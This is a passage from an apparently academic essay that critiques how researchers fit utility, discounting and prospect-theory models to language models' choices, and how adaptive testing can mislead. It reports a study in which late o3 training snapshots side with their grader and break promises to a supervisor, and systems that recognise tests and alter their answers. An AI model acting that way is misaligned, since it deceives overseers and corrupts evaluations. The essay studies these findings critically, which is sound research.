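The candidate set here contains every way of assigning a mean and a variance to each event, so it excludes any system whose liking for an event depends on the alternative. Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 percent of the time. If the procedure has tested only the first two pairs and the variances are equal, the formula predicts that A will beat C 95 percent of the time, but the true figure is 20 percent. The procedure would be slow to test A against C because they have the widest gap in fitted utility. This delay is an inference from the selection rule. The low rate of cycles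 suggests that such cases are rare in the largest systems.

An optional last step relies on the formula even more. When the fitted utilities predict an untested choice with enough confidence, the procedure records the prediction as if it were an answer and refits the utilities. If the formula is wrong about that pair, the procedure counts the wrong prediction as data supporting the formula.

Mazeika and his coauthors also estimated how systems trade lives in one country against lives in another. They fitted U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives and dropped cases where the curve fitted badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b, so a difference of 2.3a gives a rate of 10 to 1. When utility rises slowly with the number of lives, a is small,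 and even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate.

The answer format can also affect a system's responses. In an experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, it had to favor one country in each pair, and its ratings differed across countries. The five-point scale added a middle option, "No preference", which GPT-4o chose for every pair. The neutral answers are not necessarily more accurate. Mazeika and his coauthors say that a system may deny such a preference when asked directly, and a neutral option may make that denial easier.

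Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim of coherence with questions that the original study had not asked. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 events from that study, with steadily more of whatever made the event desirable or undesirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As an event improves, a coherent system should choose it at least as often. Across 16 system configurations, choice frequency never fell in only 59.5 percent of the seven-point curves. Yet a simple regression on the version number predicted held-out choices well, with an average score of 91.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent when the version numbers were shuffled. A formula can therefore predict most choices even when the system often breaks the ordering that the formula assumes.

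The 59.5 percent is hard to interpret because a curve that stays flat also passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on, had the highest share of passing curves, 80.1 percent, and the lowest share with a statistically reliable trend, 58 percent. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only on its initial text had the reverse pattern, with 10.1 percent passing and 87.4 percent showing a reliable trend. The measure favors systems that answer decisively and penalizes tiny dips in curves that mostly rise.

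Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to choices also predict another kind of behavior. They fitted the same type of formula to the choices of seven language models in four domains, and it predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then had the language models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Each comparison paired an entry written for an outcome the language model had ranked high with one written for an outcome it had ranked low.

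Judges who did not see the outcomes preferred the high-ranked side in 51.2 percent of cases (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). With a direct instruction to try hard, the win rate was 76.8 percent. Attaching a harmful cause to success lowered it to 40.5 percent, so the systems did not simply ignore the consequence. In three of the four domains, however, both outcomes were about saving lives, so even the low-ranked one was good. Zhou and Ackerman tested only one kind of incentive, and the utilities might predict other behavior. If the utilities describe only how a system answers A-or-B questions, we should expect this pattern of accurate predictions in that format and chance performance outside it. Discounting tests with people can fail similarly, giving reliable scores that predict little about self-control.

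### Borrowed curves

Mazeika and his coauthors also compared two theories of delay discounting. They had AI systems choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months, and estimated the amount at each delay that was worth the same as $1,000 now. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic curve matched GPT-4o's choices closely, unlike the exponential, and hyperbolic fits improved as systems became more capable.

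With only two candidate models, one would have fit best even if a system discounted in some third way. The clearest sign that neither model fits would be answers that form no orderly curve, but the researchers excluded systems with such answers from the main analysis, so the trend describes only systems that discount in an orderly way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that the others may be common. The fitted choice surfaces of most systems in that study, including several that reason before answering, lacked the steady pattern that discounting theories require.

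Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower in language models than in people. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. In another test, they offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. Their main subject, Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 percent of the time, and its choices depended on the order of the options. This suggests that such a system can be mistaken for an indifferent one. If it always chooses the option listed first, averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, which a utility formula treats as a tie.

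For risky choice, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used a single candidate, prospect theory with the Tversky-Kahneman weighting curve. They put 35 pairs of lotteries to seven language models, 256 times each. Four of the systems illustrate the range of results:

| System | Loss aversion | Weighting curvature | Average error in choice probability | Improvement over guessing (pseudo-R²) |
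|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, earlier study | 2.63 | 0.685 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Wang and his coauthors considered a fit unreliable if the average error was above 0.20 or the pseudo-R² was below 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B and one other system failed both criteria. Qwen2.5-7B passed and had the smallest error of all seven systems, but its loss aversion was 0.01, which means a loss counts a hundredth as much as an equal gain. Wang and his coauthors interpreted such extreme values as a sign of irregular choices.

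A low pseudo-R² can also come from near-random choices, even if the theory predicts the choice probabilities exactly. Qwen2.5-7B's low score and small error together imply that it typically split its choices about 70 to 30. With choices like these, a small error is weak evidence that the theory describes how the system weighs losses.

The fitted theory also has no separate parameter for how consistently the system chooses, so the exponent on money has to account for inconsistency too. Lowering the exponent shrinks the differences between lotteries and pushes predictions toward 50 percent. Most of the reliable fits had exponents between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper interprets these values as mild risk aversion, but they may partly reflect noise in the system's choices.

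When Wang and his coauthors replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely," matched to the probability each system gave the phrase, loss aversion and probability weighting shifted substantially. Each condition had 8,960 choices, and the confidence intervals were narrow, but the researchers computed the intervals by simulating choices from the fitted prospect theory model, so they measure precision on the assumption that prospect theory is right.

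### Adaptive exams

Most adaptive tests of language models measure ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) offers them as an alternative to fixed benchmarks, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for medical questions. That test starts with a random question, estimates the system's ability after each answer, and selects the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. It stops once it meets a preset criterion. The test in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops as soon as it has clearly separated the systems it is ranking. It used 32 percent fewer questions and cost 39 percent less than adaptive tests of fixed length.

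In a basic adaptive test, the candidate models are the positions on a single ability scale. A system at position θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))). Suppose a system gets half of all questions right whatever their difficulty, perhaps because half of them were in its training data. No position on the scale describes this system. Under the formula, the most informative question is one whose difficulty equals the current estimate of θ, where the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The system also succeeds half the time on these questions, so its answers don't reveal the misfit.

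The precision of the estimate starts at 1 if the prior is a standard normal distribution, and each answer adds 0.25. After 36 questions, the precision is 10, the squared standard error is 0.1, and the reported reliability is 0.9. But the estimate depends only on luck, and a second test with different questions would typically put the same system about one standard deviation away on the ability scale. Randomly chosen questions would reveal the problem in a single session, because the system would miss half of the very easy ones.

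This example is a calculation, not a published result. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) raises the general concern that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, and notes that giving each system different questions makes the systems harder to compare.

### Whose wishes a system follows

Other researchers ask what a system is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The system may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards. Both goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

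Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing the system's beliefs. They trained one copy of a system on invented documents that describe the grader as wanting one thing and another authority as wanting the opposite. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. If G is the grader, D the other authority and R the rate of some behavior f, the measure is

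Δ = logit R(G wants f, D does not) − logit R(D wants f, G does not)

Logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a positive Δ means the system sides with the grader. The four candidate authorities are the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which is a control that should matter little. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version they tested, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions.

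They studied four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. The shift toward the grader grew from the early to the late snapshots, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. In another test, the system had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time with the roles reversed. The early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The log-odds gap between the conditions was about 4.2 late in training and 0.75 early on.

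Højmark and his coauthors first checked the method on systems whose target they knew, much as Sun and Sloman did with simulated people. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method recovered the target in most cases, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that copy and to the original model's lean toward the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but if they had not known the target, the same results would have looked like those of a system that mildly favors its grader.

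The authors acknowledge that an authority outside their list, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behavior, might have a stronger influence than the grader. Their pilot experiments suggest what a missing target could look like. The documents in those experiments described only one authority's preference, and behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority it was. For example, the copy trained to please leadership read that EU law preferred a coding style, concluded that leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

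Setting two authorities against each other was meant to remove this confusion. Presumably, the method works when one of the two is the real target. If neither is, the system may follow whichever authority it associates with the real target, or it may show no gap. The lack of a gap could also mean that the documents failed to change the system's beliefs. Researchers could use the three trained copies to test directly what happens when neither authority is the real target, for instance by running the copy that pleases users on conflicts between the grader and leadership.

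Bayesian methods for inferring goals have a similar limit. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes one that infers a reward function, a formula for scoring outputs, from a system's preferences between pairs of outputs. It returns a distribution over reward functions, and a wide distribution means that many of them explain the behavior. The candidates are the functions that the method's adjustable weights can produce. If none of them matches the system's goals, the theory that Berk began predicts that enough data will usually still narrow the distribution around the closest one. A narrow distribution therefore doesn't prove that the candidates are adequate. The method also separately checks how useful the inferred reward is in practice, which might catch the error.

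### Where the psychology record carries over

None of these studies reports an experiment like the one Sloman and colleagues ran on simulated gamblers, which compared adaptive and random questions when every candidate model was known to be wrong. Any conclusion about AI systems in that situation is therefore an inference from the psychology research.

The inference is strongest for the adaptive exams and for the pair selection in *Utility Engineering*. In both, as in ADO, the assumed formula is used both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a machine answers, so the choice of questions can decide the conclusion, as it did in the two-interval example. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, 68 percent of the curves for systems without reasoning passed when the events concerned life and species, compared with 38 percent when they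 concerned personal freedom. An adaptive test that concentrated on either topic could give a misleading overall result.

Højmark and his coauthors fixed their questions in advance, so active learning bias does not arise in their study. Their list of questions still determines which beliefs they instill and which answers they can get. The same is true of the discounting and lottery studies that did not adapt their questions.

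### Where AI systems differ from human participants

Researchers can run far more trials on an AI system than on a person. The 2009 forgetting experiment collected 162 recall tests per person, while Ajayi and her coauthors' design needs about 420,000 choices from each system. Chang and colleagues used a set of 3,792 discounting questions for GPAL. Asking a language model each question 20 times would take 75,840 trials, less than a fifth as many as Ajayi's design needs, and would measure its choices across the whole set without assuming a discounting curve. Saving trials, the main reason for using ADO, therefore matters much less with AI systems.

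Choosing trials efficiently still matters when there are very many questions or each one requires changing the system. Collecting twenty answers to each of the 124,750 pairs in *Utility Engineering* would take about 2.5 million trials, and Højmark and colleagues had to train each of their 36 copies on about 20 million tokens, or word fragments. Being able to run many trials also does not fix a test that keeps repeating the same questions.

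Cheap trials make it easier to repair a list of candidate theories. In the risky-choice reanalysis, adding theories and reusing the 30 old answers left the true theory at 0.29. When the system being tested is a language model, a researcher can add a theory and immediately ask new questions designed for the longer list. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes new candidates, while numerical methods score them and guide the choice of experiments. The list is then no longer fixed, but it still lacks any theory that the language model never proposes.

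A researcher can also start every question in a fresh conversation, so the system does not tire or remember its earlier answers. Differences between participants, which probably confounded the 2009 runs, disappear when every stage tests the same system. Højmark and his coauthors gave two copies of one system opposite beliefs, which is impossible with a person. However, repeated trials can add little information. Ajayi and her coauthors set the randomness of the answers to its minimum, and a system at that setting mostly repeats its answers. Their 20 trials per comparison may therefore provide little more information than two trials, one for each order of the options.

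A preference measured in a fresh conversation may also differ from one that operates during a long task. Mazeika and his coauthors tested this by asking their questions after software engineering logs, and the utilities hardly changed. The utilities were also strongly correlated across seven languages and several wordings. This is good evidence that the forced choices are stable, although the neutral option and the writing tasks changed the results more than the wording did.

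Researchers can inspect an AI system's internal activity, which they cannot do in a memory experiment. Mazeika and his coauthors trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to estimate utilities from that activity. In larger systems, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe trained to reproduce a utility formula can only confirm that the system encodes something like that formula, and would not reveal structure the formula leaves out.

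Rios-Sialer and colleagues located a preference about time in the middle and upper layers of Qwen3-4B. In many of the same layers, they could also read an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95 percent accuracy. Reading a quantity from a layer is therefore weak evidence that it drives the model's choices. Changing the model's internal activity is a stronger test, and the best adjustment multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

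Inspection does not prevent systems from recognizing a test. On tests of reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. In other transcripts, a system treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with leadership instead. Højmark and his coauthors instilled beliefs through training partly to avoid such recognition, but they doubt the method will keep working if future systems can detect the change.

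People would have needed a strategy that spanned many trials to manipulate Ray's adaptive tests, but a language model that recognizes one question as a test can change its answer immediately. Adaptive selection may make recognition easier, since the questions that best separate theories are often unusual. This is an inference, because the studies above do not compare how often systems recognize adaptive and random questions.

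Each release is also a new subject. When Ahn and colleagues tested students a month apart, the reliability of the students' discount rates was about 0.8. The o3 snapshots came from one training run, yet they responded very differently to the same conflict. Ajayi and her coauthors found no steady trend with model size either. With reasoning switched on, 58.2 percent of curves passed for the smallest GPT-5.4 system, 74.3 percent for the middle one and 58.6 percent for the largest.

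Results from an earlier release may therefore make a poor prior for the next one. Cheap trials can correct that prior, but if no candidate model fits the new system, an adaptive test may not select the questions that would reveal the change. Højmark and his coauthors caution that their trend comes from a single training run of one family of systems, and that other training setups could give different results.
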